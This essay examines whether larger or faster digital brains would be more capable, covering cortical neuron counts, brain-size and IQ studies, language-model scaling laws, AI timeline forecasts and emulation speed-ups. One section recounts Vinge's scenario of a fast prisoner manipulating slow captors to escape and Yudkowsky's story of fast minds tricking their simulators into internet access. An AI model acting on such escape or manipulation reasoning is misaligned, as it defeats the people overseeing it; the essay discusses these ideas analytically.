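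They used stereology, in which researchers count cells at systematically sampled places in thin slices and scale up to the whole. They found 30.9 million neurons per cubic centimetre in a neocortex of 1,209 cubic centimetres:

30.9 million × 1,209 ≈ 37 billion.

The study covered ten animals, with about 198 neurons counted in each.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, tested the method on the minke whale, for which an earlier stereological study had estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons. They dissolved the right half of one minke's brain, with its cortex in 148 pieces, and doubled the result to get 3.2 billion. They haven't counted a pilot whale's neurons, but their formula predicts 3.0 billion for the short-finned pilot whale, less than a tenth of Mortensen and colleagues' figure for the closely related long-finned species.

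Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the earlier results on undersampling. The stereologists counted at most 215 neurons in each minke brain, in about 250 small sampling frames, so the average frame held less than one neuron. The criticism is fair, but undersampling doesn't fully explain the gap. The random error in a count of about 200 is roughly 1/√200, or 7 per cent, and it should make some totals too low, but Mortensen and colleagues' lowest total among ten pilot whales was 29.1 billion. Sampling too often from crowded areas of cortex wouldn't explain the minke result either, because a total of 12.8 billion requires an average of about 11,300 neurons per milligram, and the most crowded piece that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found had 4,510.

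The new method could also be wrong. If the antibody failed to mark some whale neurons, the researchers would have counted them among the other cells. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues reply that their count of 133 billion other cells is reasonably close to the 98 billion glia in the earlier study. But 9.6 billion unmarked neurons would be only 7 per cent of the 133 billion, so they could easily go unnoticed.

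The lower count still seems more likely. It fits the pattern in the whale's relatives on land, and the isotropic fractionator has given similar counts to careful stereology in direct comparisons. An early count through the full thickness of a fin whale's cortex gave 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram, which is well below the later stereological figures, though nearly three times the new average for the minke. Caspar and colleagues had used the high whale counts to argue against Herculano-Houzel, but withdrew that argument after the minke result. If whales have only a few billion cortical neurons, that would largely resolve Bostrom's puzzle that whales have a larger cortex than people but no language.

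But animals with the same number of neurons may not be equally capable. A minke's cortical neurons have shorter branches and fewer synaptic spines than a giraffe's, so each probably receives less information. All of the minke's cortical neurons also contain a protein involved in producing heat, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that neurons warming the brain may be worse at processing signals.

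### Crows and parrots

Brain mass alone doesn't determine how many neurons an animal has. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) reports neuron counts for 28 bird species, made with the soup method. Songbirds and parrots had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's forebrain that corresponds to the cortex. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion, slightly more than a rhesus monkey.

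This fits what the birds can do. Crows and their relatives make or use tools and solve problems by analogy without the six-layered cortex of mammals. This sort of thinking evidently doesn't require a heavy brain or one wired like a mammal's.

The cylinder task fits the hypothesis less well. An animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal must still go to the open end instead of pecking or grabbing at the food through the wall. Ravens and crows succeeded in 96 per cent of trials, but the parrots in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* succeeded in only 45 per cent. The two groups have similar neuron densities and brain sizes, so nobody could have predicted this difference from their neuron counts. They often do equally well on other difficult tests, so the cylinder task may measure one particular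 skill. Alternatively, parrots may be more inclined to touch things with their beaks.

Caspar and colleagues know of only one study that related ability to measured neuron counts and also accounted for the resemblance between related species. It found that birds with more neurons more often try new foods or new ways of feeding, and that both absolute and relative measures were linked to this behaviour. Caspar and colleagues call neuron counts noisy predictors, which seems fair, and point out that some small-brained fish match primates on certain tasks. A large difference in cortical neurons is probably some evidence of a difference in species' general ability, but a difference of 20 or 30 per cent is very weak evidence.

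### Brain volume and IQ

People are easier to compare with each other because they can take the same test. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, combined 88 studies with more than 8,000 participants. The correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other:

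0.24² ≈ 0.058, or about 6 per cent.

Brain volume accounts for 6 per cent of the variation in IQ. There are also signs that researchers were more likely to publish strong results than weak ones.

Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* by announcing their analysis in advance. They used scans and test scores from 13,608 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and adjusted for height, age, sex, social background and ancestry. The correlation between brain size and scores was 0.19, which accounts for 3.6 per cent of the variation in scores. The reasoning test was very short, which makes scores less reliable and lowers correlations. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, combined four tests from the same project and found a correlation of 0.28. A larger meta-analysis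 by Pietschnig and colleagues (2022), with over 26,000 people, again found 0.24. There is now little doubt that the correlation exists, though it is small.

A brain can be larger because it has more neurons, larger neurons, more glia or more white matter. MRI scans can't count cells, so they can't directly show whether the number of neurons explains the association between brain size and intelligence. Nave and colleagues found that grey matter accounted for most of the association, which is compatible with neurons being responsible. Caspar and colleagues describe a moderate link between intelligence and indirect measures of neuron number in people, with marked differences between the sexes.

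Researchers have counted neurons directly only in small numbers of brains, after death. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons in the human cortex. Within each study, the highest count was at least twice the lowest. The lowest count in any of the three, 7.2 billion, is hardly more than a chimpanzee's. Some of this spread must be measurement error, but if even half of it is real, ordinary people differ greatly in how many cortical neurons they have and much less in what they can do.

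A correlation also doesn't show that a larger brain causes a higher score. Good nutrition in childhood might increase both. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) compared siblings, who mostly share a home and family income. In a sample of 1,022 people, the sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. This rules out many differences between families as the explanation, and makes it more likely that brain size has some causal effect. It doesn't rule out genes that both enlarge the brain and improve it in other ways.

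A rough calculation shows what the correlation would imply for a larger digital brain. Human brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10 per cent of the average. With a correlation of 0.24, a brain one standard deviation larger goes with

0.24 × 15 = 3.6 more IQ points.

Doubling brain volume is an increase of ten standard deviations, which would add 36 IQ points if the whole correlation were causal and the relationship stayed linear. No one has a brain anywhere near that size to check this against, but the same assumptions can be tested on smaller brains. A chimpanzee's brain is about 70 per cent smaller than a person's, or seven standard deviations, so by this reasoning a person with a brain that size should lose 25 points and have an IQ of 75. People with an IQ of 75 can talk, hold a job and bring up children, and no chimpanzee can learn to do what they do. Either the relationship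 is far from linear, or chimpanzees lack something besides volume.

### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Experiments can test causes more directly than scans can. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs and Benefits of Evolving a Larger Brain* (2013), Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, small tropical fish, for large or small brains relative to their bodies. They weighed the parents' brains after the fish had produced young, then bred the offspring of large-brained and small-brained parents in separate lines. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed in size by about 9 per cent.

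Female guppies with larger brains were better at learning to tell two symbols from four to find food, but males showed no such advantage. Larger brains also came with smaller guts, especially in males, and 19 per cent fewer offspring in the first brood. In a later experiment, the lifespans of large-brained guppies were 22 per cent shorter than those of small-brained ones.

Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, later used the soup method to count neurons in 53 females from the fifth generation. The average brain had about 4.3 million neurons. Brains in the large-brained lines were 15.4 per cent heavier and had 11.9 per cent more neurons. Neurons were packed about as densely in both groups, and earlier measurements had found that 11 brain regions were in the same proportions in both. The breeders had in effect scaled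 up the whole brain, which is close to what someone enlarging a digital brain might try first.

By then, large-brained guppies had also done better at learning mazes, choosing mates, avoiding predators and unlearning an old rule when the reward moved. Their eyesight was no sharper, so better vision probably doesn't explain the results. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, switched the rewarded choice ten times. Fish with larger brains learned and remembered better, but they were no more likely to discover the efficient strategy of changing their choice as soon as the reward moved. Having twelve per cent more neurons seems to have made the fish somewhat better at the kind of learning they already did, but not capable of a new kind.

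This is the best experimental evidence that a larger brain can be a more capable one, but it has weaknesses. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned in 2013 whether the first results showed better cognition. The later tests all used descendants of the same three large-brained and three small-brained lines, so they aren't independent replications. Selection may also have favoured genes that affect motivation or metabolism as well as brain size. The result also hasn't clearly carried over to mammals. Caspar and colleagues cite a study of laboratory mice that found no link between an individual's neuron count and its performance. Adding human genes to mice and marmosets has produced extra cortical neurons, but these experiments don't establish how much the extra neurons help.

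### From the last enlargement to the next

Human evolution seems to suggest that larger brains are more intelligent. Over about three million years, our ancestors' brains tripled in size, and they went from making simple stone tools to doing science. Schoenemann argues that a change with such serious drawbacks must have brought a substantial benefit. If the larger brains made this progress possible, a digital brain three times larger than ours might exceed our intelligence by as much as ours exceeds that of our early ancestors.

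The anatomy gives this argument some support. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. A person has about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee. Increasing the human count by the same factor would take it from 16 billion to about 41 billion, well within the range that computers can already simulate as point neurons.

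But organisation changed along with size. According to Hofman, people devote a greater share of the cortex to association areas, which combine information from the senses, and the small columns of neurons in parts of the human prefrontal cortex are wider than in other primates. He considers the change in the columns minor compared with the growth of the cortex as a whole. Even a minor change could matter a great deal if it made language possible. *The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals* considers patterns of connection at least as important as neuron numbers. Some evidence from people supports this view. In a brain-scanning study described in a Scientific American article, which Overcoming Bias' *Whence Better Brains?* quotes, people with more direct communication between brain areas had higher IQs.

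Culture is an even stronger rival explanation. In the same blog post, Hanson calls the accumulation of culture our main advantage over other primates, and thinks it needed only minor changes in the brain's organisation. People who lived 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no writing or mathematics. A modern engineer can do more than they could mostly because of what other people have discovered and taught. Hanson still thinks neurons were important, because large brains let our ancestors live in big groups and retain what they learned. On this view, brain size had an unusually large effect because it helped start the accumulation of culture. Culture is already accumulating, so enlarging the brain again might bring a much smaller gain.

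The larger brain also evolved alongside a longer childhood. Schoenemann calculates a correlation of 0.83 between the logarithm of brain weight and the age at which females mature in non-human primates. Comparisons between species therefore can't easily separate the effect of more neurons from the effect of more time to learn. An engineer who tripled the size of a brain but gave it only a few months of experience would reproduce only one of these two changes.

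These replies weaken the inference from our past, but they don't show that further enlargement would be useless. An emulation of an educated adult would already have human brain organisation, language and culture, which a chimpanzee with more neurons would not, so extra neurons might be what the emulation lacked most. Or they might bring diminishing returns, as the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin expects for biological brains, partly because larger brains use more energy and signals take longer to cross them. Those constraints would be different in a computer. We can't tell from animals which possibility is right, because no living species combines our brain organisation and culture with substantially more cortical neurons.

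## What larger artificial neural networks have gained

Artificial neural networks are the only learning systems that engineers have enlarged many thousandfold while measuring the results, though they can't show directly what extra neurons would do for a human mind. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks of one basic design with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, a range of about two millionfold. These and later results suggest that a larger network gains a good deal if it also has more training data, but much less otherwise.

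### Parameters and synapses

A parameter is an adjustable number in an artificial network, and people often compare it to a synapse. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters, and a human brain has about 570 times as many synapses.

Parameters are only loosely comparable to synapses. A parameter usually keeps its value once training ends, whereas a synapse keeps changing as the brain learns. Synapses also take time to transmit signals and sometimes fail to transmit them. A language model like GPT-3 applies the same parameters to every word it reads, while most synapses are idle at any moment. A training program calculates how each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts all of them together, but a synapse can respond only to what reaches it, such as the activity of the two neurons it joins and the chemicals around it.

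An artificial unit is also much simpler than a neuron, whose branches process signals before they reach the cell body. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) had to train artificial networks with five to eight layers of units to predict the spikes of a detailed model of one neuron from a rat's cortex.

Nobody can convert a result about parameters into a number of neurons or IQ points. Asimov Press compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers. But any system that learns from examples can have too little capacity or too few examples, so the general relationship between size, experience and performance may still apply to brains.

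### The scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss for that token is −ln p, so better predictions have a lower loss. Researchers average this loss over a large amount of text.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly as models grew. With plenty of data, each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent. The shape of the network hardly mattered. For example, a network with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But the gains diminished if only the parameters or only the data increased. A model eight times larger needed about five times as much data to get the full benefit of its size.

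Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a company with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found instead that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

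Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computing as training Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

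They summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters. A sets its overall size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
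- B/D^β is the penalty for having limited data, where B and β play the same roles.

The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a graph in the 2022 paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. The constants fitted these points poorly because the fitting program had stopped too early and the paper had rounded the results too much. The constants also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. A new fit to the recovered points gives about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that this ratio holds even though some of the parameter counts behind it may be off by 15 per cent.

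With the new constants, the formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Here is what it predicts for Chinchilla and for some larger versions:

| | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters, same data | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| Ten times the data, same parameters | 0.081 | 0.032 | 1.931 |
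| Ten times both | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss by 0.045, and increasing the data tenfold lowers it by 0.043. The next tenfold increase in parameters would lower it by only 0.020, and the one after that by 0.009. An infinitely large model trained on the same data would do slightly worse than a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data. The gains from parameters and data are nearly equal with the new constants, but with the original ones, ten times the data would lower the loss by about 50% more than ten times the parameters would.

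### Extra capacity without extra experience

Chinchilla had plenty of data for its size, and a network that is short of data gains even less from growing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on how many times they could be repeated. With standard training methods, raising the number of parameters tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. The larger networks were overfitting, learning accidental details of the training text that didn't help with new text.

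Kim and colleagues then increased weight decay, a method that keeps pulling parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Larger models now always did better, but with a limit. With N in billions, their results fitted

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02.

By this formula, increasing the parameters from 1.4 billion to 14 billion would lower the loss by 0.03, and any further increase, however large, would lower it by at most another 0.003.

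The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used doesn't account for all of this, because it treats the penalties for size and data as independent. It therefore predicts that a shortage of data will hurt small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that a shortage hurts larger models more. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the formula, which is greater for larger models and smaller amounts of data. Even with this correction, once the text has been repeated a certain number of times, further repetition does harm and a larger model is a better use of the computing power.

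A human brain seems to have very little experience for its size. A person of 30 has lived for about 950 million seconds and has 100 trillion synapses, or about 105,000 for every second of life. To match Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, each second would have to provide about two million tokens. The eyes take in a great deal of information every second, but most of it repeats the second before. If the comparison holds even roughly, an adult has far more synapses than experience to train them, and adding more synapses would help little.

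However, Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to reach the same loss. People learn to speak from far fewer words than any leading language model reads, and their surplus of synapses may be one reason. An enlarged digital brain might therefore learn more from each new experience. It would still need new experience to benefit, because widening a network without changing what it does adds no knowledge.

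Kim and colleagues also compared one large network with several small ones. They trained networks of 300 million parameters separately and averaged their predictions. Three networks combined this way did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size, possibly because each happens to learn different features of the same text. This suggests that several digital brains might sometimes outperform one huge brain. But copies of one adult would begin with the same memories and habits, so they would lack much of this variety until they had lived apart for some time.

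### Whether lower loss means greater ability

A loss of 1.974 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent. Ten times the parameters would raise that probability by about half a percentage point, but a small change in loss can go with a large change in ability. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.000, only 0.026 higher than Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla did clearly better on MMLU. Most tokens are either easy or impossible to predict, and the few that require knowledge or reasoning hardly affect the average loss.

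The gains can also be uneven. Xu and colleagues improved their training by hiding random words from the model, and the loss of their largest model fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The model improved on six of eight measures, gaining 10.2 points on a test of yes-or-no questions and 2.2 on a science test. Kim and colleagues' best group of networks beat their best ordinary model by 9 per cent on average across three benchmarks. These are small models, but the results agree with Chinchilla's. Lower loss usually brings greater ability, but it can't be used to predict which abilities will improve.

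### Where the gains come from now

Companies no longer aim for 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Many companies therefore train a smaller model for much longer, sometimes on 2,000 tokens per parameter. Data is also becoming harder to find. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the text on the web grows by 3 per cent a year while the computing power spent on training grows fourfold. At those rates, ten years would bring a third more text and a million times more computing power.

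OpenAI's 2025 models show how priorities changed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August, very likely took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Every previous GPT had taken more than the one before. OpenAI hasn't published the figures.

The explanation lies in the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, which used to take about 100 times as much computing as everything that followed. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves. Since 2024 they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This teaches the model to reason at length before it answers, which takes more computing each time someone uses it. Epoch AI roughly estimates that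 models trained with these methods need only a tenth of the pre-training to reach the same performance. For example, a model with 20 million dollars of pre-training and 2 million of the new post-training would perform about as well as one with 200 million of pre-training and 2 million of the older post-training.

GPT-4.5's extra size may have helped as much as expected, but less than better training methods did for the same money. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post in tmychow's personal newsletter, estimated from Meta's Llama 3 models how much the extra pre-training should have helped, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least that well on benchmarks. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI was disappointed because a smaller model from Anthropic was better at coding.

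Scale still mattered. In September 2025, Epoch AI said reinforcement learning was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of all training, and it expected GPT-6 to need more computation than GPT-4.5. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't measure exactly how much each factor contributes.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives a broader comparison based on Epoch AI's data. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of that power about 3 times as effective each year. By this measure, improvements in how networks are organised and taught have contributed nearly as much as added computing power. A digital brain with more neurons but the same learning rules would get only part of the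 benefit that artificial networks have had.

### The brain as a yardstick for AI

For decades, forecasters have used the size of the human brain to estimate when computers would match human intelligence. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions a second to do what the retina does. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he calculated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second, and he expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s. His forecast relies on the assumptions that the rest of the brain is about as efficient as the retina and that suitable software would arrive once the hardware did.

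In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared four methods of estimation and consulted more than 30 experts. He concluded that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ calculations a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. CerebroSim, the simulation of 86 billion randomly wired neurons, sustained about 24 times that rate and performed no tasks. The two results are compatible because Carlsmith estimated what a well-designed program would need, and a program that copies the brain's neurons one by one may need far more.

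In a 2020 forecast known as Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. She made several guesses based on biology and took a weighted average. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with how far ahead the system had to plan, from seconds to years. Another was the total computation done by the brains of every animal that ever lived, which she put at 10⁴⁵ calculations. She then estimated when AI companies could afford the average amount, with a median date in the early 2050s.

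According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast was right that computing power would drive progress and roughly right about spending and chip prices. Its main mistake was about algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year instead of 200. She had admitted that she spent less time on this number than on any other. As a result, effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year and not 3.6-fold. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve powers of ten. At a steady rate, the time needed to cover that distance is

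12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or

12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years.

When an analyst named John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, the predicted date moved to 2030.

Alexander thinks the biological guesses hardly affected the result, because at the faster rate a tenfold error in the computing required moves the date by only a year. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating this requirement was the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. A larger error would matter more, and a millionfold one would move the date by about six years. The forecasts were most useful as a rough check that computers were approaching the right scale. They couldn't show that a machine of that scale would be intelligent, and counting a brain's neurons or synapses can't show that a digital brain would be either.

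### Whether digital brains would arrive in time

Brain emulation is getting easier. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse's connectome would take up to 17 years, and that human checking alone would cost 7 to 21 billion dollars. According to an Asimov Press essay, it may now be possible in about five years for 100 million dollars. One reason is a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. Researchers can also use protein labels to give each neuron its own colour, and Google's PATHFINDER software checks the tracing automatically. The essay's forecast for emulating a human brain is still within the next few decades, not the next few years.

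Other AI will probably get there first. Alexander puts current forecasts for AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, though some more cautious forecasts fall outside that range. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for a demanding definition of AGI, counting only dates before 2100. If the experts are right, the first human emulation might arrive at about the same time. Recent progress makes the earlier dates more plausible. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the research group METR estimates that the length of task an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can complete half the time is at least 16 hours of a skilled person's work.

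Advanced AI could also speed up brain emulation, especially by tracing neurons and writing software. It could do less to shorten the time it takes to slice and image a brain, or to watch an emulated mouse for months to see whether it learns as a living one does. An emulation might follow AGI by only a few years, but it would then have to compete with AGI. The synapses of a human-sized digital brain would need at least 1.2 petabytes of memory, about 8,600 times the 140 gigabytes that Chinchilla's parameters take up at two bytes each. A digital brain that was larger or faster than a person's would need even more hardware, and companies that only wanted intellectual work done would probably spend the money on other AI.

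The Asimov Press essayist first became interested in emulation as a way to make advanced AI safer by giving it human thought and values. He is less sure of this now because AI is developing so quickly. Whether advanced AI or emulation arrives first matters less for other purposes. He still sees value in emulations for understanding how brains work and for trying some experiments on a computer before doing them in animals or people. An AI that reasons better than any person would not replace an accurate model of a patient's brain, nor would it be the person who hoped to live on as an emulation.

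## What a faster mind could do and what would hold it back

Adding neurons to a digital brain has uncertain benefits, partly because the new neurons need experience before they do anything useful. Running the same brain faster avoids this problem. No model the size of a human brain comes near running thousands of times faster than real time today. An emulation of a person at that speed would have more time to think, but what it achieved would also depend on the problem and on how quickly the rest of the world responded.

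### A day at ten thousand times normal speed

A faster computer runs an emulation through the same steps in less time. If the input speeds up too, as it could in a virtual world on the same machine, the emulation has the same thoughts as it would at normal speed and can't tell the difference. Speed therefore adds no new kind of thought, but it does change how fast the mind runs relative to everything outside the computer.

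A mind that runs k times as fast as the original person has kT hours of subjective time (time from its own point of view) for every T hours of real time. If a task needs nothing from outside the mind, the fast mind can do in T hours what the original person could do in kT hours.

| Speed-up | Subjective time in one day | Subjective length of a 5-second sentence | Real time for a year of thought |
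|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 50 seconds | 36.5 days |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 83 minutes | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 14 hours | 53 minutes |

Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's description of life in the bottom row, where the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Both figures are about right, since ten hours of reading would take 3.6 seconds and a four-hour afternoon would feel like four and a half years to the emulation. Bostrom also imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which drifts towards the carpet for several hours while the emulation reads some scientific papers and takes a nap. Several hours is too long, since a one-metre fall would last about 75 minutes of subjective time.

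Talking to an ordinary person at this speed would be like exchanging letters, so a fast emulation would need other fast minds nearby to talk to. Hanson's *The Age of Em* puts the greatest comfortable distance for a virtual meeting at 15 kilometres for emulations with a speed-up of 1,000. Beyond that, the signal delay would seem longer to them than a person's normal reaction time. At a speed-up of 10,000, the limit falls to 1.5 kilometres.

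### A fast dog and a slow jailer

The best-known argument that speed isn't enough comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a speed-up of 10,000, the dog would live those thousand years in five weeks, but it would presumably still think like a dog. Vinge called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better as well as faster. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, suggested that better architecture and learning methods may matter more than processing power.

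Vinge thought even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. For every minute the captors experienced, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to an escape.

The two stories are compatible, because the prisoner only has to do something that a person could do with enough time. The dog shows that some minds gain almost nothing from extra time, but it is a poor guide to how much a person would gain, because people, unlike dogs, can write down what they worked out last year and build on it.

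Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* takes speed much further. The stars begin to flicker, sending people one bit of data a second. After six weeks they have a picture of about 4 million bits, and then nothing comes for ten years. By the third picture, physicists have worked out most of the laws of the universe it came from. The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim aliens who run our universe as a simulation. People eventually trick them into giving access to their internet, order some proteins by post and use them to build tiny machines. This takes half a billion years for the people and three days for the aliens, which implies a speed-up of

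(5 × 10⁸ × 365) / 3 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰,

or 60 billion.

Yudkowsky argues that scientists extract far less from their data than they could. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, at least as one hypothesis among several. It could plausibly think of the theory, because mathematicians invented the geometry before Einstein needed it. But relativity changes the apple's fall by less than one part in a billion. No webcam could detect that, so the superintelligence would need better measurements to know whether the theory was true.

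The people in the story also have advantages besides speed. Their average IQ is 140, there are billions of them, and each generation learns from the last. A lone emulation sped up 60 billion times would have none of these advantages except perhaps the IQ.

### Faster designers of faster computers

A fast mind might use its time to build a faster computer for itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the result a "speed explosion", and quotes an early version of the argument by Yudkowsky. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of subjective work by their designers. Once the designers themselves run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is

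2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

by which time there have been infinitely many doublings. Physics would stop the process before then, but possibly at a speed far beyond a human's.

In an "intelligence explosion", each machine designs a more intelligent successor. Chalmers regards this as logically independent of a speed explosion, and doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, but the two explosions could happen together. If every generation were twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, ten generations would take just under four years and produce a machine about 1,000 times as fast and 2.6 times as intelligent, assuming that intelligence can be meaningfully measured in such multiples.

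Chalmers doubts that brain emulation could start an intelligence explosion by itself. A programmer can keep improving a learning program, but beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain isn't a more intelligent one. Fast emulations might still help by finding another method sooner. He also considers diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent. In that case no later machine would be more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first designer.

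The speed explosion would also be limited by the time it takes to manufacture chips. Suppose design takes half of the original two years, building and testing take the other half, and only design speeds up. Every doubling then takes at least a year. Ten doublings take 12 years instead of four, and speed grows at a steady exponential rate rather than exploding.

### Whether unlimited time would be enough

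In one sense, an ordinary person could solve any problem, given long enough. *Genius dogs*, a 1997 post to an internet mailing list, points out that a person with enough paper, time and patience could carry out any computation by hand. If everything a superintelligence does is computation, then a person following the right program could produce the same output.

But the person would need the program, which is where the intelligence would be. Running it by hand would also be slow. If the program needed Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and each took ten seconds by hand, the person would need about 300 million years to work through one second of the program. Working 10,000 times faster, they would still need about 30,000 years.

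Without the program, the person could try possibilities at random, but speed is almost useless for that. If a proof uses 50 different symbols, each extra symbol multiplies the number of possible proofs by 50. A mind that runs 10,000 times faster could therefore search through proofs only

log 10,000 / log 50 ≈ 2.4

symbols longer in the same time. Mathematicians find long proofs because they have ideas about where to look, and more time helps only if it brings more ideas.

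Sometimes faster thinking would greatly shorten the work. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly alone and in secret, before he announced a proof in 1993. At 10,000 times the speed, that work would have taken about six hours. A colleague then found a gap in the argument, which took Wiles another year to repair with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

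A long chain of reasoning is likely to contain mistakes. If a person gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that 1,000 steps are all correct is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

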